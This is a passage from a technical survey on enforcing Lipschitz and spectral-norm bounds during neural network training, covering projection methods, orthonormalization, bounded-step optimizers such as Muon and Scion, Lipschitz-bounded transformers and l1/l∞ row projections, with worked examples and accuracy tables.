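Rescaling also takes much less computation. One round of power iteration on a 1,000×1,000 matrix takes about two million multiplications, whereas clipping normally requires a full singular value decomposition, which takes billions. If only one singular value is above the limit λ, as in the example matrix, subtracting (σ₁ − λ)u₁v₁ᵀ gives the exact projection without a full decomposition, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and u₁ and v₁ are its singular vectors. Spectral capping and the spectral hammer, which developers use with certain newer optimizers, also avoid the decomposition.

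Clipping the singular values of a 3×3 convolution usually produces a filter as large as the whole image, and cutting this filter back to 3×3 can raise the norm above the limit again. Rescaling multiplies every weight in the filter by the same number, so the filter stays 3×3.

### Test accuracy with an l2 limit

Gouk and colleagues wanted better accuracy on new images, so they compared their limit with other ways to prevent overfitting. One of these, which they call spectral decay, is Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm regularizer. Gouk and colleagues published a preprint in 2018 and a journal version with new experiments in 2021. The table gives test accuracy in percent for both. VGG is a plain convolutional network, and WRN is a wide residual network. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. SINS-10 has larger images but only 9,000 for training in each run.

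| Dataset and network | 2018: neither | 2018: spectral decay | 2018: l2 limit | 2021: neither | 2021: spectral decay | 2021: l2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 88.39 | 87.30 | 88.98 | 90.43 | 90.14 | 92.57 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-10 | 95.33 | 95.58 | 95.64 | 95.13 | 95.21 | 95.32 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 56.14 | 56.21 | 57.51 | 65.46 | 65.32 | 68.25 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-10 | 78.30 | 78.26 | 78.98 | 77.94 | 77.93 | 79.00 |
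| SVHN, VGG | 96.95 | 96.41 | 96.59 | 96.90 | 96.88 | 96.94 |
| SVHN, WRN-16-4 | 97.92 | 9.09 | 97.88 | 97.97 | 98.02 | 97.93 |
| SINS-10, VGG | – | – | – | 63.73 | 63.81 | 69.96 |
| SINS-10, WRN-16-4 | – | – | – | 68.26 | 76.85 | 75.89 |

In the 2018 preprint, VGG19 reached 88.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the l2 limit and 87.30% with spectral decay. This gap of 1.7 points grew to 2.4 in the 2021 journal version. The accuracies themselves can't be compared between the two versions, because the preprint's VGG networks had no batch normalization in these runs, while every network in the journal version did. In a separate preprint run, the l2 limit combined with batch normalization reached 93.25%, compared with 90.45% for batch normalization alone.

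In the table, spectral decay has an accuracy of 9.09% on SVHN, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Gouk and colleagues reported that training had failed to converge. In the journal version, it converged and reached 98.02%, slightly above the 97.93% for the l2 limit. The failure probably came from the particular settings of the 2018 experiment, so it is weak evidence against penalties in general.

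The l2 limit clearly helps VGG networks on three of the four datasets. It makes less difference to residual networks, except on SINS-10, where it raised accuracy by more than 7 points and spectral decay raised it slightly more. Besides comparing a limit with a penalty, these results compare different norms. For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato penalize the norm of a matrix whose rows are the filters, while Gouk and colleagues limit the norm of the convolution itself.

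In the preprint, Gouk and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a spectral norm limit of 4 for each layer, running one round of power iteration per step. They also ran power iteration to convergence after training and found that the norms of some layers were slightly above 4. They concluded that anyone who needs a guarantee should limit the l1 or l∞ norm instead, because those can be computed exactly.

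A limit of 4 would be far too high for certification in any case, because if all 19 weight layers of a standard VGG19 reached it, the product of their norms would be about 275 billion. A developer who wants a product bound near 1 has to keep every layer's norm near 1, a much tighter constraint than those used to get these accuracy figures.

Choosing the limit takes some care even when accuracy is the only goal. Gouk and colleagues scaled the best limits for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 up and down together. Slightly lower limits sharply reduced accuracy, while higher ones gradually reduced it towards that of an unregularized network. The best values varied so much between datasets and architectures that they could not recommend a typical range.

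They predicted in their preprint that the method would add only a few percent to training time. In a later measurement, however, an epoch of VGG19 training took 52 seconds with the l2 limit, 48 with spectral decay and 40 with neither.

### Normalizing in the forward pass

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) introduced spectral normalization, a kind of forward-pass normalization, in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* to stabilize networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones. The program stores an unconstrained matrix V and uses Ŵ = V/σ₁ in every forward pass, where σ₁ is a power-iteration estimate of V's spectral norm. Unlike the rescaling step of Gouk and colleagues, this division also enlarges matrices whose norm is below 1.

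The gradient passes back through the division to V. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Ŵ, and u₁ and v₁ are the top singular vectors, the gradient with respect to V is

(1/σ₁) · (G − ⟨G, Ŵ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ),

where ⟨G, Ŵ⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The second term accounts for the change in σ₁ when V changes. It makes a practical difference in the small problem above. If the program uses 3V/σ₁ to impose a limit of 3, the gradient is zero at the clipped matrix, which is the correct solution. At singular values of 3 and 1, where rescaling after the step gets stuck, the gradient is not zero, and training continues to raise the smaller one.

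This gradient is always perpendicular to V. A plain gradient step therefore increases V's Frobenius norm, and as σ₁ grows with it, the factor 1/σ₁ makes later steps smaller. Weight decay on V can counteract this growth without changing the network's output, because dividing by σ₁ cancels any change in V's scale.

When training ends, the developer has to export Ŵ. If someone loads V into a program that omits the division, the layer can amplify its input far more than the certificate assumes, by a factor of up to 6.7 for V = [[3, 0], [4, 5]]. Storing Ŵ as fixed numbers also prevents the estimate of σ₁ from changing if the network runs in training mode again.

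Dividing by an estimate of the spectral norm does not guarantee that Ŵ has a norm of at most 1. If power iteration returns 6.672 for the example matrix, Ŵ has a norm of 1.0055, and ten such layers have a product bound of 1.056 instead of 1. The error is often this small, but confirming that requires an upper bound on the true norm.

### Orthonormalizing with the Björck iteration

Rescaling and spectral normalization control the largest singular value but don't keep the others from being small, which is a problem when the limits are tight. In their preprint, Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to fit a sine curve with a small, fast ripple on top. With a limit of 1 for every layer, the networks could not fit even the sine, although its slope never exceeds 1.

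*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* gives a theoretical reason to expect such trouble. It shows that a single-output network with ReLU or similar activations and layers with norms of at most 1 must be a linear function if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. ReLU sets some of its inputs to zero, which removes the part of the gradient that would have passed through them. The paper's remedy is to use an activation that sorts small groups of numbers, which preserves the length of the gradient, and to make each weight matrix orthonormal, with all its singular values equal to 1. The paper proves that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, its weight matrices can be made orthonormal without changing the function it computes.

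The Björck–Bowie iteration, which changes each singular value by σ → 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, can produce orthonormal matrices. The program stores an unconstrained matrix V and applies the iteration to it in each forward pass. Gradients flow back through every round to V, so the optimizer accounts for the orthonormalization. Two or three rounds per forward pass were enough for most of training, with at least 15 at the end. The developer then exports the orthonormalized matrix.

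The iteration converges to an orthonormal matrix if all the singular values start above 0 and below √2. Dividing V by its spectral norm, or by any larger number, before the first step ensures the upper limit. If V has n columns, one such number is √n times the largest column sum of absolute values. For the example matrix this is √2 · 7 ≈ 9.90, while the spectral norm is 6.708. The table shows how the smaller singular value changes with each choice of divisor.

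| Rounds | After dividing by 6.708 | After dividing by 9.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.226 |
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.481 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.968 |

The cruder divisor delays convergence by about one round. The final result is the same in both cases, the rotation [[0.894, −0.447], [0.447, 0.894]].

Stopping early causes a different problem here than in spectral normalization. The formula 1.5σ − 0.5σ³ maps every number from 0 to 2 to a number between −1 and 1. So if the norm is provably at most 2 before the first round, it is at most 1 after any number of rounds, apart from rounding errors. The certificate stays valid, but the smaller singular values may not have reached 1, so the layer may weaken some signals more than it has to.

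*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* compares the Björck method with spectral normalization on fitting a high-dimensional cone, a function with slope 1 everywhere. The networks had three hidden layers of 512 units. They fitted the cone better and in fewer training steps with Björck orthonormalization than with spectral normalization, and the difference grew with the number of dimensions. Orthonormal layers are especially suited to functions with slope 1, so this result does not show how much classifiers gain.

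The drawback is the added computing time. One round on a 1,000×1,000 matrix took 0.02 seconds in the paper's tests, so three rounds per step for a single layer of that size would add about an hour and a half to a training run of 100,000 steps. The paper also describes a shortcut that computes only the product of the orthonormalized matrix with a vector of activations. The shortcut is over 50 times as fast for three rounds, but the number of multiplications triples with each further round, and by ten rounds it is slower than the full method.

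### Momentum, Adam and less frequent projection

Many optimizers store information from earlier steps, and rescaling the weights does not change it. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, for example, a single gradient that raises the norm in one step raises it by 90% as much in the next, 81% as much in the one after, and so on. These later increases add up to nine times the original one. Correcting the weights at the end of every step removes each increase and keeps the norm within the limit, but if the correction is a rescaling, it also shrinks the smaller singular values each time.

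A developer could reset the momentum after each correction, but this would also discard useful information about other directions. Alternatively, the developer could remove only the part of the momentum that points along u₁v₁ᵀ and would raise the norm further. Gouk and colleagues' published algorithm corrects only the weights, yet they still got good results with Nesterov momentum for residual networks and with Adam for the other networks.

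Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. A projection that matched these steps would use the same estimates to scale each entry's contribution to the distance. Clipping and rescaling don't use these estimates, which may affect the solution training finds but not whether the final weights are within the limit.

Correcting the weights only every k steps saves time. Gouk and colleagues measured that the l2 limit added 12 seconds to a 40-second epoch, so correcting every tenth step would add about one second. The norms can grow between corrections. If each step raises a norm by at most 0.1%, ten steps raise it by at most about 1%. Power iteration may also need more rounds, because the weights have moved further since the last estimate.

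Temporary violations of the norm bound do not matter for the certificate, but a large correction at the end can change the network's predictions after the developer has measured its accuracy. Near the end of training, it is safer to return to correcting after every step, and to test the network only after the last correction.

### Saving and averaging the weights

Before saving a network, the developer should rescale each layer's weight matrix one last time, using a proven upper bound B on its norm instead of the power-iteration estimate. Dividing the matrix by max(1, B/λ) guarantees a norm of at most λ. If B is slightly too high, the matrix ends up slightly smaller than necessary.

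Methods that adjust a penalty during training have more trouble holding the norms to a target. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) penalize the product of all the layer norms. From time to time, they multiply the penalty's coefficient by the ratio of the current product to the target. Gouk and colleagues had tried a fixed penalty on the product and found deep networks difficult to train with it. The adjustable version worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the product kept rising above the target and falling below it. For their autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, Kuang and colleagues therefore reported the last set of weights that met the target.

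If the product exceeds the target by some factor, dividing the weights and bias of the classifier's last layer by that factor brings the product down to the target. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so the predictions stay the same.

Developers often average the weights from several points in training, because the average tends to classify new images better. This is safe for a norm limit. If A and B both have norms of at most λ, then

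‖(A + B)/2‖ ≤ (‖A‖ + ‖B‖)/2 ≤ λ.

The same argument covers any weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to 1, including an exponential moving average, as long as the program saves each copy immediately after a correction.

Averaging does not preserve orthogonality. The average of two rotations whose angles differ by θ has singular values of cos(θ/2). Averaging the rotation from the Björck example with the identity matrix gives singular values of 0.973, and ten such layers in a row would reduce every signal to 76% of its original size. In the extreme case, the average of the identity matrix and its negative is zero. A certificate that assumes a norm of at most 1 remains valid, but the developer should orthonormalize the averaged matrix again to bring its singular values back to 1.

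The constant of a batch normalization layer is a learned multiplier divided by a standard deviation. When networks are averaged, this constant cannot exceed the largest one among the original networks if the variances are averaged along with the multipliers. But developers commonly recompute the variances by running training images through the averaged network, which raises the constant if the new variances are smaller. The bound therefore has to be computed after this step.

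### Projecting weights that are already trained

Rescaling the layers of an existing ReLU network does not help certify it without retraining, because every certified radius stays the same. Dividing each weight matrix by a positive number, and adjusting the biases to match, divides all the scores by the product of those numbers. The margins therefore shrink by the same factor as the product bound.

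Clipping can change the radii, because it lowers some singular values relative to others. With the example matrix as the classifier again, the input (1, −1) has scores of 3 and −1, a margin of 4 and an l2 radius of 0.42. Rescaling the matrix to a norm of 3 reduces the margin to 1.79 and leaves the radius at 0.42. Clipping the singular values at 3 instead raises the radius to 0.94. The margin stays at 4 because this input lies entirely in the direction of the smaller singular value.

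However, clipping the matrix changes the class of the input (1, −0.1) and moves the decision boundary closer to (1, 1), from a distance of 1.18 to 0.79. In a deep network, clipping every layer strongly enough to get useful radii would probably ruin the accuracy unless further training restored it.

*CertViT* alternates between lowering the Lipschitz bound and recovering the accuracy lost by doing so. It starts from pre-trained vision transformers with 5 million to 660 million parameters. According to its abstract, earlier methods for training Lipschitz-bounded networks start from scratch and only work for networks with fewer than 6 million parameters.

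*CertViT* alternates between a proximal step, which lowers the Lipschitz bound, and a projection step, which is meant to preserve the accuracy of the pre-trained weights. In general, a proximal step replaces a matrix with the one that minimizes a penalty plus half the squared distance from the original. With a penalty of t times the spectral norm, it would lower the example matrix's largest singular value by t and leave the other unchanged, as long as the first remained the larger. "Projection" here means a move back towards the original network's behaviour, whereas Gouk and colleagues use it for a move into the permitted range of norms.

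The abstract claims better certified accuracy than the best networks trained with Lipschitz bounds from scratch. For the vision transformers, it mentions robustness against standard attacks, which is weaker evidence than a certificate. Lowering the weight norms also does not give a product bound for a transformer with standard dot-product attention.

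## Optimizers whose bounded steps turn weight decay into a constraint

Rescaling and clipping reduce a weight matrix's norm after an optimizer step has pushed it over the limit. A developer can also limit the step itself. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all the weights by a small percentage at each step. If no step can add more than a known amount to the spectral norm, this shrinkage keeps the norm below a fixed number. Without a limit on the steps, weight decay is only a penalty that discourages large weights and does not guarantee a bound on the norm.

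### The limit of 1/λ

Let η be the learning rate and λ the weight decay coefficient. (In the previous section, λ stood for the limit on a layer's norm.) Each step replaces W by (1 − ηλ)W + D, where D is the optimizer's update. Suppose that the spectral norm of D is at most η and that ηλ is at most 1. If ‖W‖ ≤ 1/λ before the step, the triangle inequality gives

‖(1 − ηλ)W + D‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η
≤ (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ.

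Once the norm is below 1/λ, it therefore never exceeds that value. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) give this argument in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

For λ = 0.1, the limit on the norm is 10. With η = 0.02, each step shrinks W by 0.2% and then adds at most 0.02 to its norm. At a norm of 10, the shrinkage equals the largest possible increase. The matrix W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] has a norm of 6.708, which can rise to at most 6.715 in one step. If a matrix's norm starts above 10, the excess shrinks by at least 0.2% per step, so it halves within about 350 steps.

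Under the spectral norm regularizer, the norm settles at g/λ, where g, the pull of the loss, is unknown. Bounded-step optimizers discard the size of the gradient, so the pull is at most 1 and the limit on the norm is 1/λ. The learning rate η cancels out, so a developer can lower it during training without changing the limit, as long as the decay factor 1 − ηλ uses the same η.

### Why AdamW has no comparable limit

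Developers most often use this kind of weight decay with AdamW. AdamW divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size, so each weight moves by roughly η per step. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (Xu, Li and Lu, 2026) treats AdamW as a smoothed form of sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss.

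This limits the largest entry of the update, but only weakly limits its spectral norm. If every entry of a 1,000×1,000 update equals η, the update stretches the vector (1, …, 1) by a factor of 1,000η. By the argument above, the weight matrix's spectral norm is then only guaranteed to stay below about 1,000/λ, or 10,000 for λ = 0.1. Entries can also exceed η. With Adam's usual settings, a large gradient after a long run of tiny ones moves a weight by about 3.2η.

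### Muon's orthogonalized update

Muon, introduced by Keller Jordan and colleagues in 2024, does limit the spectral norm of its steps. Like other optimizers, it averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix M. If M has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon replaces it with UVᵀ, which has the same singular vectors but singular values of 1, and subtracts ηUVᵀ from the weights. If M were the example matrix, the update would be −η times the rotation [[0.894, −0.447], [0.447, 0.894]]. Momentum cannot enlarge the step, because Muon orthogonalizes the matrix after averaging the gradients.

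A full singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of an odd polynomial, much like the Björck–Bowie iteration. Developers choose the polynomial to bring small singular values close to 1 quickly, but a fast polynomial can overshoot 1. The limit of 1/λ holds only if the resulting singular values never exceed 1. If they can reach some m > 1, each step can add mη and the limit becomes m/λ.

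In their largest experiments, Newhouse and colleagues used a polynomial that can raise a singular value to 1.145. With λ = 0.1, the limit would be 11.45 instead of 10. Ignoring the difference would make the product bound for ten layers 3.9 times too low. They allowed for the overshoot when they set the strength of their own constraint, and added another 5% for rounding errors.

Other details of an implementation also change the limit:

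- Some versions of Muon multiply the step by √(outputs/inputs). A layer with 256 inputs and 1,024 outputs then has a limit of 2/λ.
- For a convolution, the limit usually applies to the matrix of filters, and the norm of a 3×3 convolution can be up to three times as large.
- Developers often train the embeddings and the last layer with AdamW, and the limit does not cover those layers.

### Staying inside a ball without projection

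The Frank–Wolfe method, also called the conditional gradient method, minimizes a function over a bounded convex set. At each step it finds the point of the set that lies furthest in the downhill direction, then moves part of the way towards it. The new position is a weighted average of two points in the set, so it is also in the set and no projection is needed.

For the matrices with spectral norm at most ρ, the furthest downhill point is −ρUVᵀ. A step that moves a fraction ηλ of the way there, with ρ = 1/λ, gives

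(1 − ηλ)W − ηUVᵀ,

which is Muon with weight decay. Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale*, point out that this reverses the usual roles of the two settings. They write the decay per step as λ and the size of the normalized update as γ, so the radius of the ball is γ/λ. The "weight decay" λ then determines how far each step moves, while the nominal step size γ only helps to set the radius. Their optimizer Scion builds on this idea, with a choice of norm for each kind of layer.

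The starting weights must be inside the ball for the guarantee to hold from the first step. Scion also has an unconstrained variant without weight decay. Each step is still bounded, but it can increase the norm by η. With η = 0.02, the norm could reach 200 after 10,000 steps from zero.

In the previous section's small example, rescaling got stuck at singular values of 3 and 1 instead of the best permitted values, 3 and 2.236. Frank–Wolfe steps also avoid this problem. Muon without momentum, with η = 0.03 and λ = 1/3, brings the larger value to 3 and keeps the smaller one within about 0.05 of 2.236. Smaller steps bring the smaller value closer to 2.236.

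### Spectral soft cap and hard cap

Useful certificates need layer norms near 1, and a limit of 1 requires λ = 1. With η = 0.02, weight decay would then shrink every singular value by 2% at every step, including those already far below the limit. Newhouse and colleagues designed the spectral soft cap to act mainly on the large ones. After each Muon step, the program applies two polynomials to the weight matrix, which change each singular value as follows:

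σ → σ − ασ³, then σ → σ + ασ³.

For small σ, the second almost undoes the first. Together they give σ − 3α²σ⁵ + 3α³σ⁷ − α⁴σ⁹, so the reduction grows roughly as the fifth power of σ.

Their theorem states that, for a weight matrix whose norm is at most a chosen cap c, there is a smallest α ≥ 0 for which a Muon step followed by the soft cap keeps the norm at most c. After weight decay and the Muon step, no singular value exceeds k = c(1 − ηλ) + η. The program solves a quartic equation for the α at which the soft cap maps k to c. If λ = 1/c, then k = c and α = 0, and the method reduces to plain weight decay.

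With c = 3, η = 0.02 and no weight decay, α is about 0.0053. The soft cap then lowers a singular value of 3.02 to 3, but lowers a singular value of 1 by only 0.00008. Plain weight decay with the same limit would lower the singular value of 1 by 0.0067, about 80 times as much.

The calculation covers only a singular value that starts at the cap, which is sufficient when η is small compared with c. Without weight decay, if η is more than about 30% of c, the combined polynomial starts to decrease before it reaches k, and a somewhat smaller singular value can end up above the cap.

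The program has to recalculate α whenever the learning rate changes. If α stayed at 0.0053 while η fell to zero, the cap would keep removing almost 0.02 from a singular value of 3 at each step, with no update to replace it. Even with the right α, the norm can shrink slightly late in training, because the calculation assumes that every update pushes directly against the cap.

The spectral hard cap approximates the clipping of singular values without a full decomposition. It uses the identity

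min(c, σ) = ½(c + σ − |c − σ|)

and obtains the absolute value from the same orthogonalization routine that Muon uses. The routine's error does not shrink with the learning rate, so errors can accumulate towards the end of training.

Newhouse and colleagues also describe a gentler version that removes a fraction φ of the norm's excess over c at each step. With Muon at learning rate η, the norm's limit is then c + η(1 − φ)/φ. For c = 3, φ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, the limit is 3.18, and it approaches 3 as the learning rate falls to zero.

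### The spectral hammer

For AdamW, Newhouse and colleagues propose the spectral hammer, which finds the largest singular value σ₁ by power iteration and sets it to c:

W ← W + (c − σ₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

However, several singular values can grow in one step, and the hammer corrects only one of them. Suppose a layer has 256 singular values at the cap of 3 and each update adds 0.02 to all of them. The hammer corrects each one only every 256 steps, by which time it has grown by 5.12, so the norm rises to about 8.1.

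The hammer suits AdamW better than Muon because AdamW's updates are often concentrated in a few singular directions, while Muon's are equally large in all of them. This is only a tendency, so the hammer isn't guaranteed to work even with AdamW.

### The sweep over optimizers and constraints

Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 transformers with 2 million parameters on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimizer, the constraint, its strength and the learning rate. They wanted to see which combinations give good accuracy at a low Lipschitz bound. For each method, they plotted the lowest validation loss found in each range of Lipschitz bounds.

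With both weight decay and rescaling, Muon reached lower losses at lower bounds than AdamW did. Newhouse and colleagues call the rescaling method spectral normalization, but they apply it to the stored weights after each step. Of the methods they tried with AdamW, only the hammer gave a competitive trade-off. They suggest that Muon's bounded steps may explain its advantage, though the sweep does not separate this from Muon's other effects on training.

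They also compared seven constraints on the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Muon. Networks constrained by rescaling, the soft cap or the hard cap came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with ordinary weight decay, and had lower Lipschitz bounds. The other methods came within 4 points. During training, the norm of the hidden layer exceeded its target only with the hammer.

A closer comparison is between two CIFAR-10 networks with the same accuracy of about 45%. The network trained with Muon and a soft cap of 3 had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. Both bounds measure vectors by their root-mean-square entry instead of their Euclidean length. With 3,072 pixel values as input and ten class scores as output, the corresponding Euclidean (l2) bounds are about 0.87 and 435.

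If the margins were equal, the first network's certified radii would be 501 times as large as the second's. The margins probably differ, because the first network gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images. Newhouse and colleagues did not compute certified radii for these networks, but they attacked both on 2,000 test images. The accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more slowly as the l2 size of the attack increased. This agrees with the theory, but the networks differ in both optimizer and constraint, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

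### Transformers with a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues limited a transformer's weights and changed its architecture to give it a finite Lipschitz bound. They removed the normalization layers, divided GELU by its maximum slope, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of the input and the block's output. They also divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d. With this scaling, attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. For larger inputs, the bound grows with the product of two input sizes.

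This worked well at small scale. One Shakespeare transformer had a bound below 2 and predicted 60% of the next characters correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline trained with AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of this size to a set loss as quickly as possible. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

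| Cap on each matrix | Method | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (speedrun baseline) | – | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| 1 | Rescaling | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| 8 | Soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| 8 | Hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8 | 71 |
| 8 | Rescaling | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2 | 103 |
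| 16 | Rescaling | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

The network with a bound of 10 lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A certified radius computed from a bound that large would be effectively zero.

The bound becomes so large because errors compound in two ways. With a cap of 16, each fully connected block can raise the bound on the size of the activations about tenfold. The bound for each attention layer contains the product of two of these sizes, so each attention layer can multiply the total by a larger factor than the one before. Newhouse and colleagues measured far smaller activations than this calculation allows, with none above 160 in a batch of 393,000 tokens. The true Lipschitz constant may therefore be much lower than the bound, but measuring one batch is not enough to prove it.

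The caps kept training stable without the normalization layers that transformers usually need. The modified architecture diverged when trained without the caps.

The runs with rescaling used only two rounds of power iteration per step, and the norms exceeded their caps by around 10%. A Lipschitz bound computed from the caps instead of the actual norms would therefore be too low.

### Sparrow and layers that need two norms

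Many language models replace the simple activation in their fully connected blocks with SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions of the input together:

W_o[SiLU(W_g z) ⊙ W_v z].

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is another name for the Swish activation. The slope of such a product grows with z, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant unless something limits the size of z. Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, puts a normalization layer in front of it and proves the bound

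C · ‖W_o‖ · (1.1 · r_v s_g + r_g s_v).

C depends on the normalization layer and the input dimension, s is the spectral norm of each matrix, and r is the Euclidean length of its longest row. This length differs from the l∞ operator norm, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

Both quantities appear because the layer multiplies W_v z by SiLU(W_g z) entrywise. If z changes by h, part of the output's change comes from multiplying W_v z by the change in SiLU(W_g z). The length of an entrywise product is at most the largest absolute entry of one vector times the length of the other. The largest absolute entry of W_v z is at most r_v‖z‖, and the length of W_g h is at most s_g‖h‖.

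No row is longer than the spectral norm, so a developer could control the spectral norm alone, but the resulting bound can be much looser than one based on row lengths. In SwiGLU layers, W_g and W_v usually have more rows than columns. If such a matrix has four times as many rows as columns, with equal singular values and rows of equal length, each row is half as long as the spectral norm, so using the row lengths halves the bound. For a square matrix, the improvement may be small. The longest row of the example matrix has length 6.403, compared with a spectral norm of 6.708.

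Pethick designed the Sparrow optimizer around this bound. For W_g and W_v, it scales the rows of the momentum matrix to equal length, orthogonalizes the result as Muon does, and then shortens any row that is still too long. Shortening rows cannot increase the spectral norm, so the update meets the limits on both row length and spectral norm if the orthogonalization does not overshoot. With weight decay, the Frank–Wolfe argument extends both limits to the weights. Most other matrices get Muon's update.

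Pethick tested the double constraint on an artificial problem with ten classes and 64-dimensional inputs, where a randomly generated SwiGLU network supplied the correct labels. The program also clipped the weights after every step, so these runs do not test weight decay on its own. At 70% accuracy, the double constraint gave a median certified radius 1.2 times that of a spectral constraint with Muon. When only 8 of the 256 rows in each of the label network's two matrices were nonzero, the two methods did equally well. The radii were small in both cases, about 0.004 for the spectral constraint at 70% accuracy, compared with a typical input length of 8.

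Sparrow also reached Muon's final loss on a small Shakespeare model in 1,220 steps, compared with Muon's 1,302. Pethick applied neither projection nor weight decay to the hidden matrices in that run, so nothing limited their norms.

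## Enforcing bounds in the l1 and l∞ operator norms

A limit on the spectral norm is only as reliable as the program's estimate of that norm. The l1 and l∞ operator norms don't have to be estimated, so Gouk and colleagues recommend them to anyone who needs a guaranteed limit. The column or row sums give the norm in a single pass over the weights, with only rounding error. For a row of 3,072 weights in single precision, that error is at most about 0.02% of the sum.

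The l∞ operator norm of a matrix is at most λ exactly when the absolute values in each row add up to at most λ, so the program can correct each row separately. The same is true of columns for the l1 operator norm.

### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate in one norm implies a certificate in the others, but the radius can shrink a great deal. If every one of n pixels changes by t, the change has size t in l∞, t√n in l2 and tn in l1. If only one pixel changes, the three sizes are equal. These two extremes determine what a certified radius r guarantees:

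| Norm of the certificate | Guaranteed l1 radius | Guaranteed l2 radius | Guaranteed l∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | r | r/√n | r/n |
| l2 | r | r | r/√n |
| l∞ | r | r | r |

A 32×32 colour image has n = 3,072 values, and √n is about 55. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.009, or about 2.3/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Researchers often test CIFAR-10 classifiers at an l∞ radius of 8/255, and guaranteeing that would require an l2 radius of 1.74. Conversely, an l∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.031. A particular network may resist larger changes, but the radius alone does not prove it.

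The same factor, √n, relates the operator norms. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) measures input changes in l∞ and output changes in l2, and bounds the resulting operator norm by √n times the spectral norm. The matrix W = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] attains this bound at the input (1, 1).

With only two inputs, conversion shrinks the l2 radius so little that the result is larger than the radius from the direct method. At the input (1, 1), W has an l2 radius of 0.632, which converts to 0.447 in l∞, while the l∞ operator norm gives 0.333. Conversion can also give the larger radius in a deep network whose training did not control the row sums, because the l∞ product bound may become looser by a large factor at every layer. Both radii are valid, so a developer can compute both and report the larger.

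*Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes that the l∞ constant is typically of interest for images, but much recent work still focuses on l2. For example, the 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues gives the spectral norm as the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer.

### Projecting the rows or columns

To limit the l∞ norm to c, the program replaces each row that breaks the limit with the nearest row, in Euclidean distance, whose absolute values add up to at most c. Mathematicians call this projection onto an l1 ball. It takes five steps:

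1. Add up the absolute values in the row. If the sum is at most c, leave the row alone.
2. Sort the absolute values from largest to smallest, as u₁, u₂, and so on.
3. Find the largest k for which (u₁ + … + u_k − c)/k is less than u_k.
4. Call the value of that fraction τ.
5. Subtract τ from every absolute value, replace negative results with zero, and restore the original signs.

The last step is called soft thresholding. It gives the nearest row because it shrinks all the weights that remain nonzero by the same amount. If one had shrunk more than another, evening out the reductions would keep the sum of absolute values the same and reduce the squared distance. The program sorts the weights to find how many remain nonzero.

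For W and a limit of 3, the first row already sums to 3, so it stays the same. In the second row, (4, 5), both weights remain nonzero, so τ = (9 − 3)/2 = 3 and the row becomes (1, 2). The projected matrix is [[3, 0], [1, 2]].

For the l1 norm, the program does the same to the columns. The column (3, 4) loses 2 from each weight and becomes (1, 2), and (0, 5) becomes (0, 3). The result is [[1, 0], [2, 3]].

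*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* applies this projection to every row after each gradient update, using the sorting method because it is simple and runs well on graphics processors. The algorithm in its appendix leaves out the absolute values, the signs and the initial check, so it works only for rows of non-negative weights that exceed the limit. With a limit of 1, it would turn (−5, 4) into (0, 1) instead of (−1, 0), and would enlarge (0.2, 0.3) to (0.45, 0.55).

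Sorting n weights takes time proportional to n log n. *Auto-Sizing Neural Networks* (2015) gives a linear-time algorithm for the closely related problem of reducing the largest weights in a row, and notes that nearly the same algorithm solves both problems.

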